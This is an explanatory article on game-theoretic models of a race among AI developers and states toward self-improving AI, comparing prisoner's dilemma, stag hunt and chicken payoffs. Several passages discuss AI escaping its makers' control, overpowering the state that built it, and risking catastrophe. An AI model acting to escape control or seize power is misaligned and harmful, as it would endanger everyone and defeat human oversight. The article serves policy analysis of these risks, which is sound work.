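# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game describes a race to self-improving AI

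## The choice between racing and pausing, and the games that might describe it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn, with little or no human help. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and predicted that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". It remained theoretical for half a century. In 2026 some AI companies are pursuing it, and their rivals and the governments of the countries where they work must decide whether to pursue it too or hold back. How well each fares depends on what the others choose. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions.

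People who discuss this choice usually compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken, but they disagree about which game fits. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer attended an October 2026 meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls that one framing there was the prisoner's dilemma, and that some attendees, including Geoffrey Irving, argued that it was inaccurate. The answer matters because each game gives the sides different incentives to keep a pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break a pause even if it were certain that the other would keep it. In a stag hunt, each side would keep a pause that it trusted the other to keep. In chicken, each side hopes that the other will be the one to hold back.

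### How near self-improving AI is in late 2026

"We are not there yet," Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June in a post that also called for an option to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic estimated that by August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, but did none of it fully on its own, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then studied the company for 11 weeks. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The twofold estimate is uncertain, because it falls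 to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. By late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its gains, but The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, rather than doing that work itself.

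### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

In the simplest model, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to push toward self-improving AI (race) or hold back from it (pause), without knowing the other's choice. Conitzer describes this as pressing or not pressing a button, but admits that the button is a convenient abstraction, since there may be no such clear-cut moment unless developers create one by defining a red line. Even Conitzer's working group at the FAR.AI meeting had to clarify what it meant by recursive self-improvement, such as whether it counts if people still do some of the steps, or only supply hardware and approve what the AI proposes.

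Two developers with two moves each can end up in four situations. Game theorists label one player's payoffs in those situations with four letters. These are A's:

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | R | S |
| **A races** | T | P |

The letters stand for temptation (T, racing alone), reward (R, both pausing), punishment (P, both racing) and the sucker's payoff (S, pausing alone). The names come from the prisoner's dilemma and suit the other games less well. In a stag hunt, for example, T is lower than R, so it isn't a temptation. Each payoff includes everything the player cares about, weighted by how likely it is. For an AI developer, that includes profit or national power and the chance of loss of control, in which the AI that wins the race obeys nobody and all players are harmed.

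Conitzer's model supplies numbers. Racing brings the racer a benefit of 1. Each AI that comes out of a race also does some expected damage, r, and both players suffer it equally, whoever built the AI. Suppose that r is 0.75 and that the damage from two racers adds up. A lone racer gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while the player who paused suffers the damage without the benefit and gets −0.75. If both race, each gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. In this table A's payoff comes first in each cell:

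| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.25 |
| **A races** | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A's *best reply* is the move that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and 0.25 by racing. If B races, A gets −0.75 by pausing and −0.5 by racing. Racing is therefore a *dominant strategy* for A, meaning that it is the best reply whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so racing is dominant for B too.

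A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. When both pause, either player can gain 0.25 by switching to racing, so mutual pausing is not an equilibrium. When only one races, the player who paused can cut its loss from 0.75 to 0.5 by racing too. When both race, a player who switches to pausing drops from −0.5 to −0.75. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both paused, when each gets 0.

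### The five games

The table above is a **prisoner's dilemma**. In the traditional story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five. Informing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the partner does, so both inform and serve five years when they could have served one. The payoffs rank T above R above P above S. Trust does not help, because a suspect who was sure the partner would stay silent would still do better by informing.

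The **stag hunt** goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both keep to their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes home with nothing. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does (R is above T) and to chase a hare if the other does (P is above S). Writers also call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

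Conitzer reaches this game by raising the damage r to 1.5 and assuming that a second racer adds nothing to it. The second assumption would hold if such AI either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody yet knows which. A racer then gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 whether or not the rival races, and a player who pauses alone gets −1.5. Pausing is better if the rival pauses (0 against −0.5), and racing is better if the rival races (−0.5 against −1.5). Both pausing and both racing are therefore equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach.

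In **chicken**, two drivers head straight at each other. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves both may die. Each driver most wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash, so the ordering is T above R above S above P. Conitzer's article has no chicken case, but a single change to the prisoner's dilemma table produces one. If the second racer does twice as much damage as the first, perhaps because haste makes both of them careless, mutual racing pays 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 each, which is worse than the −0.75 from pausing alone. Racing is then the best reply only to a rival who pauses.

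Chicken has two equilibria in which the players choose a definite move, and in each, one player races and the other gives way. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these numbers, each player races one time in three, so both race one time in nine. In a research agenda on conflict and cooperation in a world with advanced AI, the Effective Altruism Foundation points out that this random equilibrium can end in a crash, as can a failure to agree on who yields. The agenda also describes the classic trick for winning, in which one driver conspicuously throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to, which gives both drivers a reason to throw out the wheel first.

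In **deadlock**, racing is always the better reply, and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Conitzer's model produces this result when the damage is small, as at r = 0.25, where mutual racing gives each player a payoff of 0.5. In **harmony**, pausing is the better reply whatever the other player does. That happens at r = 1.5 if the damage adds up, because racing then harms the racer more than it benefits them.

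The comparison below leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random. The sample numbers come from Conitzer's model, except for the payoff for mutual racing in chicken.

| Game | Ordering | Sample T, R, P, S | Equilibria | Is mutual restraint an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 0.25, 0, −0.5, −0.75 | Both race | No |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P > S | −0.5, 0, −0.5, −1.5 | Both pause; both race | Yes, one of two |
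| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 0.25, 0, −1.25, −0.75 | A races and B pauses; B races and A pauses | No |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 0.75, 0, 0.5, −0.25 | Both race | No |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | −0.5, 0, −2, −1.5 | Both pause | Yes, the only one |

The equilibria in the table depend only on the order of the payoffs. The size of the payoffs matters when a player is unsure what the rival will do and has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

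In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both players, but fear of it deters only a player who expects the other to race. A player who is confident that the rival will pause does better by racing.

### From arms races to AI

Scholars of international politics used these games to think about weapons long before anyone applied them to AI. The best-known case is the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states both build up their arms, though both would gain from disarming, because neither wants to disarm while the other builds. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda cites two works from the Cold War. In 1971 Glenn Snyder reviewed applications of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken to international politics. In 1978 Robert Jervis discussed each of the classic games in an influential treatment of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other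 states less safe.

The agenda also cites Jervis for the theory that the likelihood of conflict depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Where defence is strong, a state that holds back while its rival arms has less to fear, so S is higher, and if S rises above P, a prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken. The comparison with weapons is less exact in other respects. A state in a missile race mostly fears the other side's missiles, but a developer in Conitzer's model suffers as much from its own AI as from its rival's, so T can fall below R even for a player who cares only about itself.

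A table with four cells also leaves out much of what states and companies do. They negotiate for years, watch one another to some extent, and hold private information about their own strength. The agenda gives all three as reasons why simple games often model such conflicts badly. A treaty with penalties would change the payoffs and might turn one game into another.

### Two comparisons that sort the games

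Most disputes about which game the race resembles come down to two comparisons among the four payoffs.

T is higher than R for a developer that prefers winning alone to mutual restraint. A developer that knows its rival will pause may have this preference if it expects that going ahead would bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals, and that its AI would stay under control. A developer that expects to lose control of the AI puts R above T, because it has little to gain from coming first.

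Comparing P with S shows whether a developer does better to race once its rival is racing. The rival already creates some danger, so the developer weighs the benefits of having such AI and of not falling behind against only the danger that a second racer adds. People who agree on how dangerous one racer is can still disagree about this comparison. At r = 1.5, Conitzer's model is a game of harmony if the damage adds up and a stag hunt if it does not, and only P differs between the two.

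A developer that would race whether its rival races or pauses is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather both pause than both race, and in deadlock if it would not. A developer that would pause in either case is in a harmony game. In a stag hunt, a developer would pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, while in chicken it would do the opposite.

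## The case that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma believe that racing is the better move whatever the rival does. In their view, a developer can win a prize too valuable to pass up if it races while its rival pauses, and will lose if it pauses while its rival races. Most have the United States and China in mind. They usually write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, or about superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. They care about self-improving AI because they see it as the quickest way from AGI to superintelligence.

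### Why a treaty might not hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that by the time governments believe in AGI enough to take its dangers seriously, they will also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break an agreement and dash for superintelligence, a move he calls "breakout", and would fear that its rival was about to do the same.

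Aschenbrenner argues that nuclear arms control was more stable than an AI pause would be, because it left both sides heavily armed. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could have overwhelmed the other with a crash programme to build more. If both had cut to zero, a side that cheated could have gained a huge advantage. An AI pause is closer to that situation, because the first side to build superintelligence in secret would face a rival with nothing to match it. Aschenbrenner thinks rapid technological change further weakens such agreements, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty and other arms limits after the First World War as examples.

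The temptation to break out makes each side prefer racing alone to mutual restraint (T > R), and the fear of being left behind makes it prefer mutual racing to restraining itself alone (P > S). In a prisoner's dilemma both sides must also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P). Aschenbrenner seems to accept this too, since he argues that a neck-and-neck race would leave no time for safety and that even victory would probably be pyrrhic. He proposes that the United States and its allies get about two years ahead. They could then use part of the lead to make the AI safe, and offer China a share of the peaceful benefits once China knew it could not win.

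Hunter Ash reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 social media post, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes. States can build nuclear weapons without using them, and mutual deterrence depends on each side keeping weapons in reserve to answer an attack. Ash argues that if AGI is as powerful as safety advocates believe, building it and "firing" it are the same act, so a state that holds back has nothing in reserve. If its rival builds AGI in secret and manages to control it, the state that paused has already lost, and it is too late to start its own programme.

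Ash's argument explains why S is so low, but S is low in a stag hunt too. A prisoner's dilemma also requires T to be above R, which requires the winner to have a good chance of controlling its AI. Ash grants this and makes an exception for anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe well above 50%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that a much lower probability is enough if catastrophe is many times worse than winning is good.

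The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and expects the United States to comply. On this view, T is above R for China, whatever the Americans prefer. The institute compares China with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union during nuclear arms control. But those governments could expect to control the weapons they built in breach of a treaty. A government that expected to lose control of its AI would have much less reason to cheat.

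### RAND's model of two countries

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Ash says how large the prize must be to outweigh the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a formula for this in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They work at RAND, a policy research organisation that has studied the prisoner's dilemma since two of its mathematicians devised it in 1950.

In the model, two countries choose at the same time between a "baseline" pace and an "accelerated" one that takes resources away from reducing risk. AGI is certain to arrive, and exactly one country gets there first. The winner receives A, and the other country receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is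 less than a half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Pausing in this model therefore means going more slowly and carefully. It does not mean stopping. These are one country's expected payoffs:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Baseline** | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
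| **Accelerate** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose that the rival keeps to the baseline. The country gains by accelerating if T is greater than R:

(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B

Collecting the terms in A and B gives

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating. Accelerating raises the country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. If the expected gain is greater than the cost, the country is better off accelerating.

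Now suppose that the rival accelerates. Both countries will incur c whatever the first one does, so c does not affect its choice. The difference between P and S is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive, so the first country should accelerate too. Both would still be better off if both kept to the baseline, because each would have the same even chance of winning without incurring c. R is therefore always above P, which is always above S, and the inequality determines where T falls in that order.

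With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the gain from speed is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c is 1, the country that accelerates alone gets 7.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 7, and the other gets 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 3. Each gets 6 if both keep to the baseline and 5 if both accelerate. The payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

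If c rises to 3, the payoffs become 5, 6, 3 and 1. A country now does better to keep to the baseline if its rival does (6 rather than 5), but still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates (3 rather than 1). This is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Their title names only one of their two results. They present the two games as alternative "worlds" and assign no values to A, B, x and c, so the model doesn't show which game the United States and China are in.

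Some of the model's assumptions favour racing. One is that a second racer adds nothing to c, which is why accelerating is always the best response to a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. They also assume that both governments assess the danger alike. If one government put c at 1 and the other put it at 3, the first would accelerate whatever happened. The second would know this and accelerate too, even though it would have kept to the baseline if its rival had shared its view.

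### Sabotage, companies and penalties

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which come from AGI breakthroughs), repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because players who meet again can punish cheating, which can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. Conditions for cooperation can appear only in Root's last model, which adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment (AI that does not do what its makers intend) and proliferation.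 Both RAND papers thus begin with a prisoner's dilemma and find a way out of it when the shared danger is large enough.

Companies may not find the same way out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In a small market, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above a critical market size they race even though they know that achieving it has a negative expected value. Dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives.

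Someone who accepts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma today can still think a treaty could work, if it changed the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues cite earlier proposals for a global consortium, modelled on Cold War arms control, that would give members real-time access to the most advanced models and penalise members that defected. With the sample numbers used above and c at 1, a country gains only 1 by accelerating alone, because T is 7 and R is 6. If a penalty or the loss of access to shared models lowered T by more than 1, the game would become a stag hunt. But the consortium would have to detect the cheating first, because a secret project that it missed would leave T at 7. Aschenbrenner and Ash are worried about such projects.

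### How decisive the prize would be

The larger the gap between winning and losing, the more danger a racer will accept. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the gap would be as large as the racers suppose. They argue that very advanced AI might let a state dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but not a rival slightly behind. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, which AI may not be able to manufacture quickly while robotics lags.

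They also doubt that any state could stay far enough ahead. Followers can copy a leading model's abilities by training on its answers, or steal the model itself. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 protects against a determined and well-resourced state. A state about to lose could also sabotage its rival's data centres or attack them with missiles. This partly answers Ash, because a state that has paused its AI work still has spies, hackers and conventional forces, which it can use if it discovers the rival's project in time.

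Aschenbrenner replies that a lead of a few months could be enough, because AI that was rapidly improving itself could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the 20-to-30-year lead in military technology that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. He even expects the leader to be able to disarm a nuclear power, using better sensors to find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones to attack its missiles.

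The Gulf War shows that a technological lead of decades can be decisive. Aschenbrenner forecasts that AI could produce such a lead within months, though he concedes that scientific limits and practical frictions might slow things down. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, leaves open whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to more actors. If it mainly spread those capabilities, coming first would be worth less.

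Aschenbrenner agrees that China could steal American models, but thinks this makes the race more urgent. A state with a stolen model could start its own intelligence explosion, take fewer precautions and overtake the state that built the model. Theft therefore makes a lead less valuable and harder to give up safely.

In RAND's formula, much depends on the size of the prize. The table keeps x at 0.25 and changes the other numbers. In the last row, the loser is conquered or permanently dominated, so B has a negative value, which Abraham and colleagues do not allow.

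| Case | A | B | c | Gain from speed | T, R, P, S | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large prize, low danger | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7, 6, 5, 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Large prize, higher danger | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5, 6, 3, 1 | Stag hunt |
| Small prize, low danger | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5, 6, 5, 4.5 | Stag hunt |
| Decisive prize, higher danger | 10 | −10 | 3 | 5 | 2, 0, −3, −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |

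If followers can catch up easily, even a modest danger produces a stag hunt. If losing is a disaster, a danger that would otherwise favour restraint no longer does. But the last row depends on RAND's assumption that somebody will build AGI even if both countries are careful, so a careful country still has an even chance of being conquered. Nobody would be conquered during a complete halt. A country deciding whether to break the halt would compare winning with the status quo, and the loser's fate would affect its choice only if it thought the rival might break the halt first.

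Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simpler numbers and warn that only their order matters. They represent the racers' view by setting T, R, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 0. They then argue that a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war, and would leave less time for safety research, so they lower P, the payoff to each side when both race, to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma because the order of the payoffs hasn't changed.

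Because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, they lower T from 4 to 3, which makes it equal to R. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than pausing, and it is better if the rival races (1 against 0). A state with any doubt that its rival will pause would therefore race. They get a stag hunt only when they raise R to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. A racer who thinks a treaty is unenforceable has no reason to accept that last change.

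Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that by starting to race, a country may convince its rival that it has to race too. This objection does not depend on the size of the prize. In a true prisoner's dilemma the effect would not matter, because the rival would race anyway. It matters if the rival is undecided, and in mid-2025 they saw little evidence that China was trying to win a race to AGI.

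They accept, for the sake of argument, that an intelligence explosion is likely, but argue that a state can have a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI. The faster the AI improves, the less time its makers have to check that they can control it. Aschenbrenner also warns that a state with a lead of only two months would have no margin for safety. If such a state raced ahead and lost control of its AI, it would not get A.

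## The case that the race is a stag hunt

People who call the race a stag hunt agree that a developer whose rival is racing should race too (P > S). But they think a developer whose rival has paused should also pause (R > T), because a developer would gain nothing from building an AI that escaped its control.

### Three races with different odds of disaster

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts answered people who feared AI but thought slowing down was pointless because China or a less cautious company would carry on anyway. These people assumed that the world was in an arms race, and Grace compared that game with two others.

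In the arms race, each player has ten units of wealth and can spend one on weapons. A player who is better armed takes everything the other has. In the "suicide race", both players lose their ten units if anyone builds, and a builder also loses the cost of building. In the "safety-or-suicide race", if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply.

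| Grace's game | Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | T, R, P, S | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms race | 0% | 9, 0, −1, −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 50% | −1, 0, −6, −10 | Stag hunt |
| Suicide race | 100% | −11, 0, −11, −10 | Harmony |

In the safety-or-suicide race, each player does best by doing whatever the other does. If the rival does nothing, a player who also does nothing gets 0. A player who builds alone loses 1 by building and is as likely to lose another 10 as to gain 10, so the expected payoff is −1. If the rival builds, a player who does nothing loses 10, whether the result is a catastrophe or a win for the rival. A player who builds too also loses 1 by building, but loses the 10 only in a catastrophe, so the expected payoff is −6.

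Grace doesn't calculate where one game becomes another, but the thresholds follow from the payoffs. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the payoff is 9 − 20p for building alone and −1 − 10p for building alongside the rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45%, a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and harmony above 90%. Grace made the payoffs up, and points out that the loss from human extinction would be more than ten times the cost of the research. If that loss were 100 units, the stag hunt would begin at about 8%.

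Above the upper limit, developers would hardly need a treaty. Grace compares them to people deciding whether to eat sand. Almost nobody does, even though no agreement forbids it, because almost everybody knows it would do them no good. If AI were that dangerous, spreading good information might be enough to stop people from building it.

Friends gave Grace an argument for racing that applies even when death is very likely. Suppose the other side will build the AI anyway, and humanity has a small chance of surviving. If humanity does survive, the whole future depends on who won the race, and the rival may have worse values or may foolishly make a half-considered version of its values permanent. This is a reason to put P above S. But it assumes that the rival will build, so it gives no reason to race against a rival that would stop.

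Grace doubts that racing is always justified, even against a rival that won't stop. In one spreadsheet model, two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each player's safety work also benefits the other. Grace chose numbers that seem to favour racing. The rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely than the other player to misuse a victory. A misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a player who works only on safety has no chance of winning. The rival's opponent still does best to work only on safety, because making the rival's AI half as safe as it could be is better than having an even chance of winning with an unsafe one.

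With those numbers S is above P, so the game is no longer a stag hunt. The result depends on the rival using the safety work, which Grace's friends doubted would happen. Grace also says the models "probably aren't very good", but they do show that a small risk of doom doesn't by itself make racing the best reply to a racer.

### Why racing might not pay even though companies race

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that companies and governments can be mistaken about which game they are in, so the fact that they are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. The paper compares AI developers to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, afraid that an enemy will get one in first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a city can't find out what is inside its own horse by watching its neighbours haul theirs.

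The race is weak evidence of which game developers are playing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Developers who distrusted each other would rationally race in either game. To tell the games apart, we would have to see what a developer did when it was confident that its rivals had stopped.

A reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, objected that soldiers from a neighbour's horse would not stay in the neighbour's city. A developer that drops out of the race can still die from a rival's mistake. Another reader concluded that a rational player can only play as hard as possible or find a way to stop the whole game. Both readers meant their comments as criticism, but the second reader's two strategies correspond to the two equilibria of a stag hunt.

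In an earlier article, written for Time in 2023, Grace compared the race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all cross by stepping carefully. One person knows that sprinting might break the ice for everyone, but thinks Bob might sprint anyway and expects to sprint more carefully than he would. Grace wrote that somebody can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI.

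### How a decisive advantage could make a race self-defeating

Grace uses games to work out what follows from a given chance of catastrophe. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford try to derive the stag hunt from the racers' own premises. They argue that the United States has reason to race to superintelligence only if two assumptions are true, and they adopt both without defending them.

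Katzke and Futerman make two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, its abilities would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and it would have to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival, a view that scholars of international relations call defensive realism. If both assumptions are true, they argue, a race exposes the states in it to three dangers.

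A nuclear power about to lose its deterrent for good would have a strong reason to attack first. It might target its rival's data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear strike, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were falling behind regularly resorted to military force.

They see only three ways the United States could avoid this danger. China might not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The project might stay secret, but data centres on that scale use a lot of power, and foreign intelligence services would be watching the researchers. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that the United States lacked the lead Aschenbrenner wants it to use for safety. Espionage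 creates a further difficulty, because the United States gains no lasting lead if China can steal its work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both more likely and worse. An AI that could overpower every army on earth could also overpower the state that built it. To get that far ahead of other armies and AIs, it would have to improve very quickly, perhaps by redesigning itself. Methods that had controlled weaker versions might then fail before anyone could develop new ones.

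**Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, a project leader or a branch of the security services, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its enemies. Congress and the courts would have no means of enforcing their decisions, so the United States could lose the liberal democracy it had raced to defend even if it won the race.

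Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would rather neither built superintelligence than build it alone. They call the game a trust dilemma, and give it illustrative payoffs of 2 for T, 10 for R, 1 for P and 0 for S. (Their printed table shows these payoffs only if the column player's number comes first in each cell. In the usual order it would show a harmony game, which contradicts their text.)

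A state in a stag hunt can still choose to race. In an example from proponents of the stag hunt view, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead because that is the smaller risk. It would do better to hold back if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

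Inspection could therefore be enough to prevent a race, by showing each state that the other is keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman add that the proof need not be perfect, because states will tolerate more doubt the more dangerous a race would be.

The three dangers affect T differently. War lowers it directly, since a country that has paused still has its missiles and has more reason to use them if it can't expect to win the race. Loss of control also lowers T, because it threatens a lone racer too. Concentration of power harms citizens but benefits the few people who would hold the power, so it may raise T if those people decide whether to race.

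Katzke and Futerman's assumption about what states want matters at least as much as their assumption about military advantage. A state that wants only to survive gains little by defeating a rival that has already stopped, so a modest danger is enough to deter it from racing, whereas a state that wants to dominate has much more to gain. Katzke and Futerman say advocates of racing want to prevent an enemy from winning, not to expand American power. But they also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that valued such superiority for its own sake might prefer racing while its rival stops (T) to both sides stopping (R).

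*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument by Katzke and Futerman, compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The comparison shows that coming first doesn't guarantee safety. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the winner gained a decisive advantage, because the American monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

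### The probability at which the game changes

Katzke and Futerman say that any "non-negligible" chance of these disasters would make both countries prefer restraint. The chance required depends on what a country would gain by winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for it.

In this model, W is the payoff from winning with an AI that stays under control, L is the payoff from losing to a rival whose AI stays under control, and D is the payoff if the winner loses control. L and D are negative. The probability of losing control is p, and it is the same whoever wins. If nobody builds the AI, nothing changes and both players get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first. One player's payoffs are then:

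- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

The post assumes that the winner takes from the loser whatever it gains, so L = −W and P comes to pD. When the rival is racing, the player faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it races or not, and racing gives it a chance to win. P is therefore above S whenever p is less than 1. Mutual restraint also beats mutual racing, because pD is negative. What remains is to compare T with R. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

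(1 − p)W + pD < 0

Since D is negative, this is the same as (1 − p)W < p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > W / (W + |D|)

Suppose that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9. The threshold is then 1/10, or 10%. These are the payoffs on either side of it:

| Probability of losing control | T | R | P | S | Game |
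| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a player who races alone has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9, for an average gain of 0.5. At a 20% risk, the player loses 1 on average. Hunter Ash supposed that the threshold is above 50%, which would require catastrophe to be less bad than winning is good. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%.

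L doesn't appear in the LessWrong model's formula, so the fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It can in RAND's model, where somebody builds AGI even if both countries go slowly. People who expect a pause to stop work completely will find the LessWrong model more apt, and those who expect work to continue more slowly will prefer RAND's.

The formula also gives a threshold for Katzke and Futerman's state, which cares mainly about survival. If such a state valued both conquest and extinction at −1 and its own victory at only 0.1, it would prefer mutual restraint once p passed about 9%.

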